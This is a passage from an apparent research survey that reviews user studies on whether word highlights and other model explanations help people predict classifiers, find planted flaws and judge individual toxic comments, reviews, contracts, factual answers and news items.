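Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to predict. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* by giving people one test review after every two practice reviews. They also let people experiment with the model. Their 173 online participants worked with classifiers that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The classifiers were right 88% to 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

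For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident or changed its answer, and they could watch its output change as they typed. They were allowed to turn "My husband and I" into "We", but not to change what the review said about the hotel. During practice, most groups also saw highlights that updated with each edit. In the test, nobody had highlights, but everyone could still see the classifier's output. On average, each person saw the classifier's output for about 225 versions of the reviews.

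Two of the groups working with BERT saw highlights from a "student" model, a simple linear classifier that Arora and colleagues had trained to copy BERT's answers on 13,700 other hotel reviews. The student matched BERT's answers 88% of the time. One of these groups also saw the student's 20 strongest cue words for "genuine" and 20 strongest for "fake".

| What people saw in practice | Correct guesses of BERT's output | Test reviews on which people changed BERT's answer |
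|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the student | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Highlights from the student and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, and accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. The same was true for a linear classifier whose highlights showed its exact word weights. People correctly guessed 54.5% of its outputs with those highlights and 53.1% without. In editing, however, the group with cue words changed BERT's answer 19 percentage points more often than the group with no explanation (95% confidence interval 11 to 27 points). The student's highlights without the list may also have helped, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level.

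Highlights that helped people during practice often gave them little advantage in the test. With integrated gradients highlights, people changed BERT's answer on 24% of practice reviews, compared with 15% without highlights, but this advantage almost vanished in the test. The advantage shrank more for the linear classifier, from 37% versus 8% in practice to 16% versus 15% in the test. Inattention doesn't explain the lost advantage, because people made far more edits to strongly highlighted words than chance would predict.

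It may seem odd that people with the cue words could change BERT's answer but not predict it. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. It computes a score

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ measures how prominent word $i$ is in the review, $w_i$ is that word's weight, and $b$ is a constant. It answers "fake" if $s$ is above zero. Someone who knows one word with a large positive weight can lower $s$ by deleting it. Predicting the answer requires adding up the weights of all the words, and few people can do that in their heads. BERT is more complicated, but the student's high rate of agreement suggests that its answers on hotel reviews followed roughly this pattern.

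A list of cue words also describes the model's behaviour across thousands of reviews, while a highlight describes its behaviour on one. Someone who sees only highlights has to work out the general pattern from the practice reviews, and 20 may be too few.

### When people expect the model to be right

People also bring their own beliefs to a prediction task. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, take the term "belief bias" from psychology, where it means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logical. The equivalent in a prediction task is to choose the answer that seems right and assume the model will give the same one. This works well if the model is accurate, so a high score may be weak evidence that the explanations helped.

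To test this, González and colleagues used two versions of BERT that answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One was a normal, fairly accurate model. They trained the other to follow an absurd rule, selecting the first place in the passage where the question's last word appears. The researchers had 123 online workers predict the models' answers, either with the ten most important words highlighted or with no highlights. Everyone saw the model's answer after each question, and the researchers treated each person's first 15 questions as practice and left them out of the analysis.

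| What people saw | Correct predictions, accurate model | Correct predictions, absurd model |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 84% | 58% |
| Simple gradient highlights | 79% | 69% |

Without highlights, people facing the absurd model gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. They never worked out its rule, even with feedback. Both kinds of highlight helped a great deal. Integrated gradients worked better on the accurate model and simple gradients on the absurd one, so the ranking from one model would not have held for the other.

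These are the strongest results for highlights in any of the simulation studies, and they come from a comparison with a proper no-highlight baseline. But the highlights stayed on the screen during the test, and leakage is especially easy in this task because the model's answer is a piece of the passage, which the highlights may simply mark. González and colleagues reply that showing ten words limits how much the highlights give away. They also argue that if the highlights are hidden during the test, people may need far more examples than a study can offer before they can predict the model, and will fall back on their beliefs if they can't learn the pattern.

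That is a reasonable defence of testing with highlights, particularly for a tool that would always display them, but it doesn't show what people learned. The absurd model followed its rule about 90% of the time, so someone who had worked out the rule should have scored about 90%, but people scored only 58% and 69%. Many were probably using the highlights to guess likely answers. Removing the highlights for the last few questions would have shown how many had learned the rule.

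González and colleagues also suggest that workers in Nguyen's experiment probably relied entirely on their prior beliefs, because the networks mostly behaved as a person would and the workers had no training phase. But in Nguyen's results, people with random highlights did worse than people with real ones, which suggests that beliefs about the reviews were not enough. The workers did need prior beliefs about individual words, such as that "hilarious" is usually praise.

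In a second experiment, which came closer to testing whether people can find flaws, González and colleagues showed 48 people the highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better in general. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had used a similar task in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), with one pair of clearly different models. When González and colleagues paired the accurate model with the absurd one, people chose correctly 89% of the time with simple gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. They then replaced the absurd model with a mediocre one, which scored about 20 points below the accurate model on a standard measure of answer quality. People with simple gradients were right 85% of the time, but those with integrated gradients were right only 52% of the time, about chance. About half of the comments from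 the integrated-gradients group were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant. So highlights can help people spot an absurd model without helping them tell a good model from a mediocre one.

### Looking for planted flaws

The main experiments in which people looked for a planted flaw used images instead of text. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sold image classifiers for identifying ten breeds of dog. Participants saw photographs, the classifier's labels and heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output. They rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

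The researchers used a sound classifier, another trained on random labels, and a third whose last layer they had scrambled. They also tested the sound classifier on breeds it had never seen in training. It mislabeled these breeds, the other two classifiers also gave wrong labels, and participants rejected the classifier in all three cases. Participants mostly based their explanations for these decisions on the labels rather than the heat maps.

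The remaining flaw was harder to spot. The researchers had trained a classifier on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a road for pugs, so that it could identify the background instead of the dog. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the labels probably revealed little about the flaw.

| Heat map | Average rating, sound classifier | Average rating, background classifier |
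|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad is a gradient method that averages over several slightly altered copies of the image. With SmoothGrad or simple gradients, participants tended not to recommend the flawed classifier, though some did. With integrated gradients, they rated the flawed classifier slightly higher than the sound one. Most participants noticed that the maps for the flawed classifier didn't mark the part of the image they expected, but they did not reject it as firmly as the classifiers that gave wrong labels. Every group saw heat maps, so the study can't show how much of the participants' suspicion came from the maps and how much from seeing every pug on a road.

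Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added that comparison group in a follow-up with 200 participants, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They again asked people whether they would recommend a dog classifier. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as the link between pugs and roads. The researchers warned only half of the participants that the classifier might rely on one.

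Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested two explanations that don't highlight anything. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, for example through a set of images with a particular background. The other method lists the training images that most influenced an output. These are the median ratings on the same scale of 1 to 5:

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
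|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues focus on whether people rejected the flawed classifier. Without a warning, no group did, and with a warning, only the TCAV group did. However, people who saw SmoothGrad heat maps rated the flawed classifier one point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning, while people who saw only labels rated it no lower. The maps may therefore have raised some doubt without convincing people that the classifier was unfit.

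The warning may also have made people give lower ratings in general without helping them tell the two classifiers apart. In the TCAV group, it lowered the median rating of both classifiers by one point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether people also became better at telling them apart.

We can't assume these ratings apply to text, where an irrelevant cue is usually harder to recognise than a road behind a pug. But a highlighted word may be easier to interpret than a blurry patch on a heat map, because a reviewer can think about what the word means. Adebayo and colleagues caution in the 2020 study that participants may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the breeds themselves. People checking an unfamiliar task might have to depend more on the maps.

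### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a flaw

Someone who already suspects a particular cue has a much easier job than someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues showed why in 2022 with a set of computer tests that involved no human participants. In one, they stamped a hospital's initials on X-rays of children's hands from one age group, and a classifier learned to rely on the stamp. A tester who suspects the stamp can choose stamped X-rays, generate the heat map for that age group and check whether it highlights the stamp. The similarity between the actual maps and an ideal map that marked only the stamp ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical.

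Even then, the maps can highlight a cue that the classifier doesn't use. When the researchers put a similar tag on photographs of dogs, the maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for a sound classifier that ignored it. A tester who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not safely conclude that the classifier was using it. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a visible object, the maps were unreliable even for a tester who knew about it.

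A suspected cue can be tested more directly by adding it to inputs and watching the output. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to make sure that their flawed classifiers really were flawed. For a cue $c$ that points to class $j$, they measured

$$P\big[f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for input $x$, and $x + c$ is the same input with the cue added. This is the share of inputs that switch to class $j$ when the cue appears. They called a classifier flawed if the share was above 85% and sound if it was below 10% for every cue and class. The method needs no highlights. A moderator who suspects that a hate-speech classifier reacts to "Black" in chess comments could do much the same by rewording the comments and seeing whether the flags disappear.

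Discovering an unsuspected flaw takes more steps. The tester has to come across an input that contains the cue, the highlight has to mark it, and the tester has to realise that it shouldn't matter. The first step can easily fail. If a stamp appears on 2% of X-rays and a tester inspects 20 at random, the chance of seeing at least one stamp is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Highlights can't help if none of the 20 X-rays has a stamp. The same problem arises with text, and it is one reason why searching for unknown flaws, as teams do in auditing games with language models, is harder than checking a known one.

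*Post hoc Explanations* concludes that the methods it tested could not reliably reveal cues that the user doesn't know about. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective, and proposes a way to score how well each kind could reveal such cues. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but a tester still has to notice and understand that information.

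For text, Arora and colleagues' list of cue words might make flaws easier to find, because a list drawn from thousands of reviews can include a suspicious word that appears in none of the reviews a tester opens. This has yet to be shown, since their participants used the list to manipulate BERT, not to look for flaws. The list would also miss any flaw that depends on word order or context, because the student model that produced it considered each word separately.

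## Whether highlights help people judge individual cases

A moderator reviewing a flagged comment has to make a decision about that comment, regardless of how the classifier usually performs. Researchers have tested whether highlights help people make such decisions about toxic comments, hotel reviews, contracts, factual questions and news. In most of these experiments, people who saw highlights did about as well as people who saw the same material without them. The clearest gains came when the model was far more accurate than the participants, or when the display included information the comparison group lacked.

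### An experiment on toxic comments

Carton and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the moderator's job, using comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so they asked participants to predict what share of other people would call it toxic: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or more. This question had a right answer for each comment and was harder than a yes-or-no judgment, so highlights had room to improve people's scores.

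The researchers chose 96 comments, spread evenly over the four bands, and split them into two sets of 48. They had 54 people rate each comment to establish the right answers. In August 2018, another 480 online workers each judged one set, with 80 assigned to each of six versions of the display. They earned a five-cent bonus for each correct answer.

The model was a rationale model built from two recurrent neural networks, a type that predates today's language models. It chose the right band for 86% of ordinary comments. For this experiment, the researchers chose comments that included many of the model's mistakes. On these, it was right half the time by the dataset's original ratings and 37.5% by the new ones, well below what people managed alone. The instructions warned participants that the model was not entirely reliable.

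| What participants saw | Correct | Rated too low | Rated too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Comment and highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Comment and prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Comment, prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Comment, prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
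| Comment, prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Carton and colleagues call the two kinds of mistake false negatives and false positives. The three percentages in each row add up to about 100%, so the false negative and false positive rates must be shares of all answers, counting those that put the comment in too low or too high a band, respectively.

Among the blind annotators in the first two rows, those with highlights were 3 points less accurate. This difference was not significant, but they made different mistakes. False negatives rose from 27.6% to 35.3% and false positives fell from 17.9% to 13.3%, and both changes remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The highlights made people more inclined to judge comments harmless (a shift in response bias), with no sign that they made people better at telling harmless comments from abusive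 ones. Copying the model doesn't explain this, because people agreed with it on 43.6% of comments with highlights and 43.2% without. This display would be worse for a platform mainly concerned with missing abuse.

Showing people the model's prediction raised their agreement with it to about 53%, and they followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding highlights changed neither their agreement nor their accuracy, which was 52.5% without highlights and 52.4% with them. If the study had its planned 80% power to detect a 5-point change, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of highlights on accuracy runs from roughly 3.6 points worse to 3.4 points better. A 5-point gain is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is possible.

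Highlights did save time. Showing the prediction alone added 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because people had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and adding highlights removed the delay. The statistical evidence for the delay is marginal because it was no longer significant when the researchers dropped 22 participants with very low scores, although the time saved by highlights remained significant. A moderation team might value spending 16% less time per comment if accuracy held up, but it would need to watch for the extra false negatives.

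The last two rows of the table show results for simpler highlights. The partial version marked only the most toxic stretch of each comment. The keyword version coloured words that a much simpler classifier associated with toxicity, regardless of context, so the marks didn't necessarily match the model's reasons. People did about as well with these as with the full highlights. This was a weak test of the differences, because the model rated about half the comments as harmless, and those comments had little or no colour in any version. Still, if highlights that revealed the model's reasons had been valuable, people should have done at least somewhat better with them than with the keyword version.

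The participants were untrained and saw the comments without the surrounding conversations. Far more of the comments were toxic than in a random sample.

### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Lai and Tan found a much larger effect when people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews came from a set of 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes by paid writers. Among people who saw the model's prediction, highlights raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. But the model was far better at the task than they were, so they could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

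Carton and colleagues make this objection to Lai and Tan's study, and it was one reason they chose so many comments that their own model got wrong. Lai and Tan's averages support the objection. People with highlights were more accurate than people without them, but their 72.5% accuracy and 78.7% rate of agreement with the model together imply that they accepted about 79% of its correct predictions and 74% of its wrong ones.

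Lai and Tan also found that participants who saw the blue highlights but no prediction did slightly better than those who saw only the review, a result that is harder to explain away. Most people don't know how fake reviews differ from real ones. For example, fakes tend to say less about where things are, which few readers would think to check. The highlights may have drawn readers' attention to useful words they would have missed. People can already recognise an insult in a toxic comment, so highlights have less to add there.

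Bansal and colleagues tested people on three tasks, including judging the sentiment of product reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone. Adding explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, but didn't make them any more accurate. This is stronger evidence against explanations than a study in which the AI doesn't help, because these participants could evidently use the AI's advice.

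### Contracts and people with legal training

Online workers reading short comments may not behave like professionals reading long documents. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore recruited people with degrees in law or administration who worked in legal jobs. Each participant read up to six non-disclosure agreements and had seven minutes per agreement to decide whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it.

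The model was Flan-T5-3B, a 2022 language model that the researchers had trained further on such contracts. It was right on 89% of test claims. Participants could choose to see its answer and confidence after a delay of at least 30 seconds, meant to make them think first. In the highlight version, they gave an answer, saw the contract with the most influential 5%, 10% or 20% of its words coloured, and answered again. Between 35 and 40 people took part in each version.

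| What participants could see | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| The same, with a role to play and a "don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| The same, with feedback after each claim | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same, with feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, with feedback and influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

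The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the highlights. When the model was wrong, people were right 26.9% of the time without highlights and 14.8% with them. This large drop could be due to chance, because the model made few mistakes. The percentages fit counts of 7 in 26 and 4 in 27, which would put the 95% interval for the effect of highlights between about 34 points worse and 10 points better. Scores this low also occurred without highlights, as in the second row, where people were right 14.3% of the time. When the model was right, people's accuracy was 84.2% without highlights and 87.0% with them, a difference that is also well within chance.

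Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues compared people's answers before and after they saw the highlights and found no consistent reduction in over-reliance or under-reliance on the model. In some cases the highlights may have increased both. In every version, people working with the model scored at least 9.5 points lower than the model alone on F1, which combines precision and recall.

Some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the dataset's labels. In a follow-up, 43 people were warned that the AI was probably mistaken, then judged only claims that it had got wrong according to those labels. Several disputed the labels. One of the researchers then checked 29 of their responses and changed the label in 11 cases, which raised the participants' F1 score on those 29 from about 35% to 79%. The researcher changed a label only when the participant's reasoning was convincing, which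 biases the new score in the participants' favour. Even so, the check shows a problem for any study that counts how often people catch a model's errors, because labels are most likely to be wrong in the cases where an accurate model disagrees with them.

Participants in the follow-up also said that the highlights helped them find the relevant part of the contract more often than they helped them notice flawed reasoning. The model had often found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so highlighting that passage did not alert them to the error.

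The researchers also gave highlights to automatic systems that decide which cases to pass to a person. Recall here is the share of the model's wrong answers that the system passes on.

| Deferral system | Recall without highlights | Recall with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, trained for the task | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, with 30 worked examples | 17.5% | 15.0% |

Highlights lowered recall in both cases. However, the percentages fit a test set with 40 wrong answers, so one system would have caught two fewer errors and the other one fewer. This is weak evidence that highlights make errors harder to detect, but it doesn't suggest that they contain a usable signal of when the model is wrong either. The best system, a version of GPT-3.5 trained without highlights, caught only 30% of the errors. Today's models are far stronger and might make better use of the same highlights.

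### Checking answers to factual questions

One possible reason for these disappointing results is that machine-made highlights are poor. If so, highlights made by people should work better. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested this in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, using questions about short Wikipedia passages. They had 40 people answer questions and highlight the words that justified their answers. They then showed answers and highlights to 136 other people and told them that everything came from an AI. Each of these participants judged eight answers as right or wrong, and four of the eight were wrong.

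The machine-made highlights came from a version of BERT and marked the 15 highest-scoring words. One set used integrated gradients, and the other used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score backwards through the network to the words.

| Highlights on the passage | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
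| Made by people | 71.9% |
| Only the AI's answer marked | 71.7% |

None of the differences was significant, but the study had only about 15 people per version, too few to detect a modest effect, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. Human-made highlights might have lowered accuracy by as much as 18 points or raised it by as much as 3. Still, these results give no reason to think that better-looking highlights would help people judge individual cases.

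Participants rated human-made highlights 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than highlights from integrated gradients, although people shown the integrated-gradients highlights had the highest accuracy of any group. People who trusted the AI more also tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly because of the design, since half the answers were wrong and suspicion was bound to help. Across all versions, including some with written explanations, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

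Pafla and colleagues point out that a highlight for a wrong answer marks whatever seems to support that answer, so the more convincing it looks, the more likely people are to accept the error. People shown the unhelpful-looking highlights from integrated gradients took longer over each answer than people shown human-made ones. The researchers suspect that the first group checked the text more carefully.

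A larger experiment on factual questions had a positive result. González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, gave 525 online workers questions that people had typed into Google, along with answers from a system that searched Wikipedia. The researchers chose questions so that half the answers were wrong. Each worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, earning 15 cents for accepting a right one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Some also received the sentence or the longer passage the system had taken its answer from.

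| What participants received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Answer, spoken | 57.2% |
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1% |
| Answer, confidence and evidence sentence, spoken | 75.6% |
| Answer, confidence and evidence passage, spoken | 70.4% |
| Answer, confidence and evidence sentence, on screen | 74.7% |
| Answer, confidence and evidence passage, on screen | 77.6% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because both groups heard the answer and its confidence, but only one heard the evidence sentence. The sentence added 7.5 points. People who heard it accepted more of the right answers (about 85% instead of 76%) and fewer of the wrong ones (34% instead of 40%). Sensitivity ($d'$) was about 1.5 with the sentence and 1.0 without it. People who read the written passage scored highest, but no group used the screen without evidence, so some of their advantage over the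 group given only the confidence score may come from reading instead of listening.

This result is compatible with that of Pafla and colleagues. In their study, everyone had the passage, and the highlights only marked parts of it. González and colleagues compared people who had evidence with people who had none. Someone who doesn't know who played a film role can't check the answer without a source, but can often check it in seconds with one. The gain therefore shows the value of supplying evidence, not of highlighting words in a text the reviewer already has. González and colleagues also discarded questions where the system gave a right answer with irrelevant evidence. Including those questions would have made the evidence less useful.

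Even good evidence misled people on some questions. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. Many people accepted this answer, although the sentence doesn't mention adoption. The correct answer was Saint William of Perth. González and colleagues attribute 60% to 65% of the cases they studied to evidence that made an answer plausible without confirming it. In another 30% to 35%, the evidence shared words with the question. For instance, people accepted that baseball's National League has 30 teams because the quoted sentence gave 30 as the total for the National League and American League together, even though it also gave the correct number, 15.

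González and colleagues also cite Feng and Boyd-Graber's 2019 finding that explanations helped players answer quiz questions. But the system was considerably better than the players, so the gain may have the same source as Lai and Tan's.

### News and misinformation

Like toxic comments, news stories often contain suspicious-looking language, but a reader may need outside facts to judge whether a story is true. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) tested SHAP highlights on 25 short news items. This is a master's thesis with 70 participants recruited through personal contacts, student groups and online forums, so it deserves less weight than the larger experiments. Its design does have some strengths, since every participant used every version of the display and answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice.

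The AI was a publicly available fake-news classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Yao chose the 25 items so that the classifier was wrong on 10 of them. With no AI, participants' final answers were right 73.4% of the time. This fell to 70.6% when they saw the classifier's prediction and score, and to 70.0% when they also saw SHAP highlights.

The breakdown by whether the AI was right is even closer:

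| Final answers that matched the AI | Prediction and score | Prediction, score and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 85 of 140 | 86 of 140 |
| When the AI was right | 192 of 210 | 191 of 210 |

In Yao's statistical model, the odds of agreeing with wrong advice were 1.04 times as high with highlights as without, but the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.50, so moderate harm or benefit is still possible. People's confidence rose more with highlights, by 8 points on a 100-point scale compared with 5 for the prediction and score. People spent a median of only 4.0 seconds on the page with highlights, compared with 2.6 seconds on the page without them, so many may hardly have studied the colours.

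Yao also tried revealing the highlights three words at a time, starting with the most influential. People then switched to wrong advice 31 of 140 times, compared with 46 when all the highlights appeared at once. The difference was not statistically clear (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.40 to 1.27), though slowing people down may have helped.

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 online workers and 27 journalists to each judge eight news items with the help of a simulated AI that was wrong on two of them. A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also saw a readability rating and highlights the researchers had added by hand, in yellow for claims relevant to the article's truth and in cyan for emotional language. The rest saw the verdict and a short written explanation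 based on material from professional fact-checkers.

The simulated AI raised the online workers' accuracy from 73% to 82%. Journalists were already at 88% and barely improved. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations helped the online workers come close to the journalists' level. Their indirect evidence is that journalists did significantly better than online workers when both groups had highlights, but not when both had written explanations. With only 8 to 10 journalists in each version, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence. The two groups did not differ significantly in the version without explanations either.

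Online workers who saw the highlights trusted the AI more and found its output more useful than those who saw only the verdict, but the study did not demonstrate a gain in accuracy. Experts had placed these highlights by hand, so a poor attribution method can't explain the lack of a demonstrated gain. If the written explanations did help more, one likely reason is that they brought in facts from outside the article, much as González and colleagues' evidence sentences gave people something new to check.

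### Whether the pattern holds across more studies

Four of the studies report enough to compare highlights with how good the model was.

| Study | Model alone | People alone | People with prediction | People with prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | 87% | 51.1% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 84% | similar to the model | 89% | 88% |
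| Yao, news | 60% | 73.4% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Carton and colleagues, toxic comments | 37.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% |

In these four studies, highlights raised accuracy only where the model was far better than the people. Four studies are too few to establish a rule, and a different selection might show a different pattern. Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments and so provide a broader check, although most of them cover AI assistance in general rather than highlights specifically.

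*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments. It measured effects as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Simply having a person check a stronger model therefore tends to make decisions less accurate than the model's own.

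Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in October 2026 in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI still did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

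In *AutoAnalysis*, the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI's output came with an explanation ($p = 0.002$). This result covers all kinds of explanation, not just highlights, and experiments were not randomly assigned to include them, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. The larger gain could also reflect people agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right, as with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and call for controlled experiments to test such associations.

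The more direct test compares people who have AI advice and an explanation with people who have the advice alone. Schemmer and colleagues searched hundreds of papers for experiments that met strict conditions and found nine. Pafla and colleagues report that explanations had no significant effect on performance in that analysis, with a difference of around 0.07 standard deviations. In Carton and colleagues' experiment, an effect of that size would be less than 1 point of accuracy. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,200 people in each group, forty times as many as that experiment had.

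## When marked text does help

Most of the highlights in the experiments so far marked words that had influenced a model. When these highlights don't help people, the colour itself may be the problem, perhaps because it distracts them or makes a decision look well supported. The highlights may also be marking the wrong words. Researchers can test these explanations by giving everyone the same task and text and changing only what they highlight.

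### Matching a summary to an article

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with 271 online participants in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*. Each participant read a short summary of a news story and had three minutes to decide which of three articles it came from. Each answered 16 of these questions, 12 of which were hard because the three articles covered much the same events. Where necessary, the researchers added a detail to the summary that was found only in the correct article, so that no other article fitted.

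Everyone also saw a score for how similar each article was to the summary, calculated with a small language model called DistilBART. The right article always had the highest score on the easy questions, but on the hard ones it did so only a third of the time, no better than a random pick.

| Coloured text in the articles | Correct answers, hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Words that raised or lowered the similarity score (SHAP) | 35.2% |
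| Three sentences that sum up the article (BERTSum) | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to each sentence of the summary | 58.6% |

Two of the three kinds of highlight made people do worse and one made them do better, all by statistically significant margins. A fifth group, whose highlights marked sentences that shared wording with the summary, also did significantly better than the group without highlights. People also answered hard questions faster when sentences were marked by meaning, taking 32.9 seconds per question, compared with 41.7 without highlights and 48.9 with BERTSum.

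So highlighting the same articles could lower people's scores by 11 points or raise them by 12, depending on what was marked. The displays also differed in how they looked. SHAP scattered two colours in many shades across individual words, and people who saw it were the most likely to complain of too many highlights. But clutter can't be the whole explanation, because people did almost as badly with BERTSum, which used one solid colour on three sentences.

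In one question that shows what went wrong, the summary said that Chile's Calbuco volcano had erupted twice in 24 hours, that the authorities had put two towns on red alert, and that rising rivers had forced people to leave their homes. All three articles covered the eruptions and the alert, but only the correct one mentioned the rivers. Neither SHAP nor BERTSum visibly marked the sentence about the rivers.

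The way each method works suggests why. DistilBART turns the whole summary $q$ and the whole article $a$ into lists of numbers, $h(q)$ and $h(a)$, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{h(q)\cdot h(a)}{\lVert h(q)\rVert\,\lVert h(a)\rVert}$$

SHAP divides this similarity score among the words of the article. Most of the similarity probably comes from the shared subject, the volcano, and a clause about rivers hardly changes it. SHAP could therefore be perfectly faithful and still barely highlight the deciding sentence. BERTSum has a different weakness. It picks out an article's main points without using the summary the participant is trying to match, and the rivers were not a main point.

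The successful method also uses a cosine, but calculates it for each pair of summary and article sentences. It then gives each summary sentence its own colour and marks the three best matches in the article with that colour, using a darker shade for a closer match. The sentence about rivers gets its own colour no matter how little of the article is about rivers. In the wrong articles, the best matches for that sentence should be pale or off the subject, which would help a reader see that the detail is missing.

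These marks are evidence highlights, and they work more like a search tool than an explanation of the model.

### How good the marks have to be

Real highlighting tools will sometimes mark the wrong passage. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) varied how often this happened. They asked 1,337 online workers one of three questions: whether a research abstract described a study of older adults, whether it described a study of technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Other workers had made the highlights, and two of the researchers had judged which were useful. Depending on the group, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights.

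Even when every highlight was useful, workers were not significantly more accurate than those without highlights. Poor highlights sometimes reduced accuracy. On the Amazon reviews, the group with 33% useful highlights was less accurate than every other group. On the question about technology, workers whose highlights were all useless did worse than those whose highlights were all useful.

Useful highlights made people faster. The median time per Amazon review fell from 15.6 seconds without highlights to 9.5 seconds when all the highlights were useful. But on the question about technology, the group with only useless highlights was fastest, at 18.5 seconds compared with 32.5 seconds for no highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to dismiss the marked text and look elsewhere. They may also have read less. Either way, a gain in speed doesn't prove that the highlights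 marked the right words.

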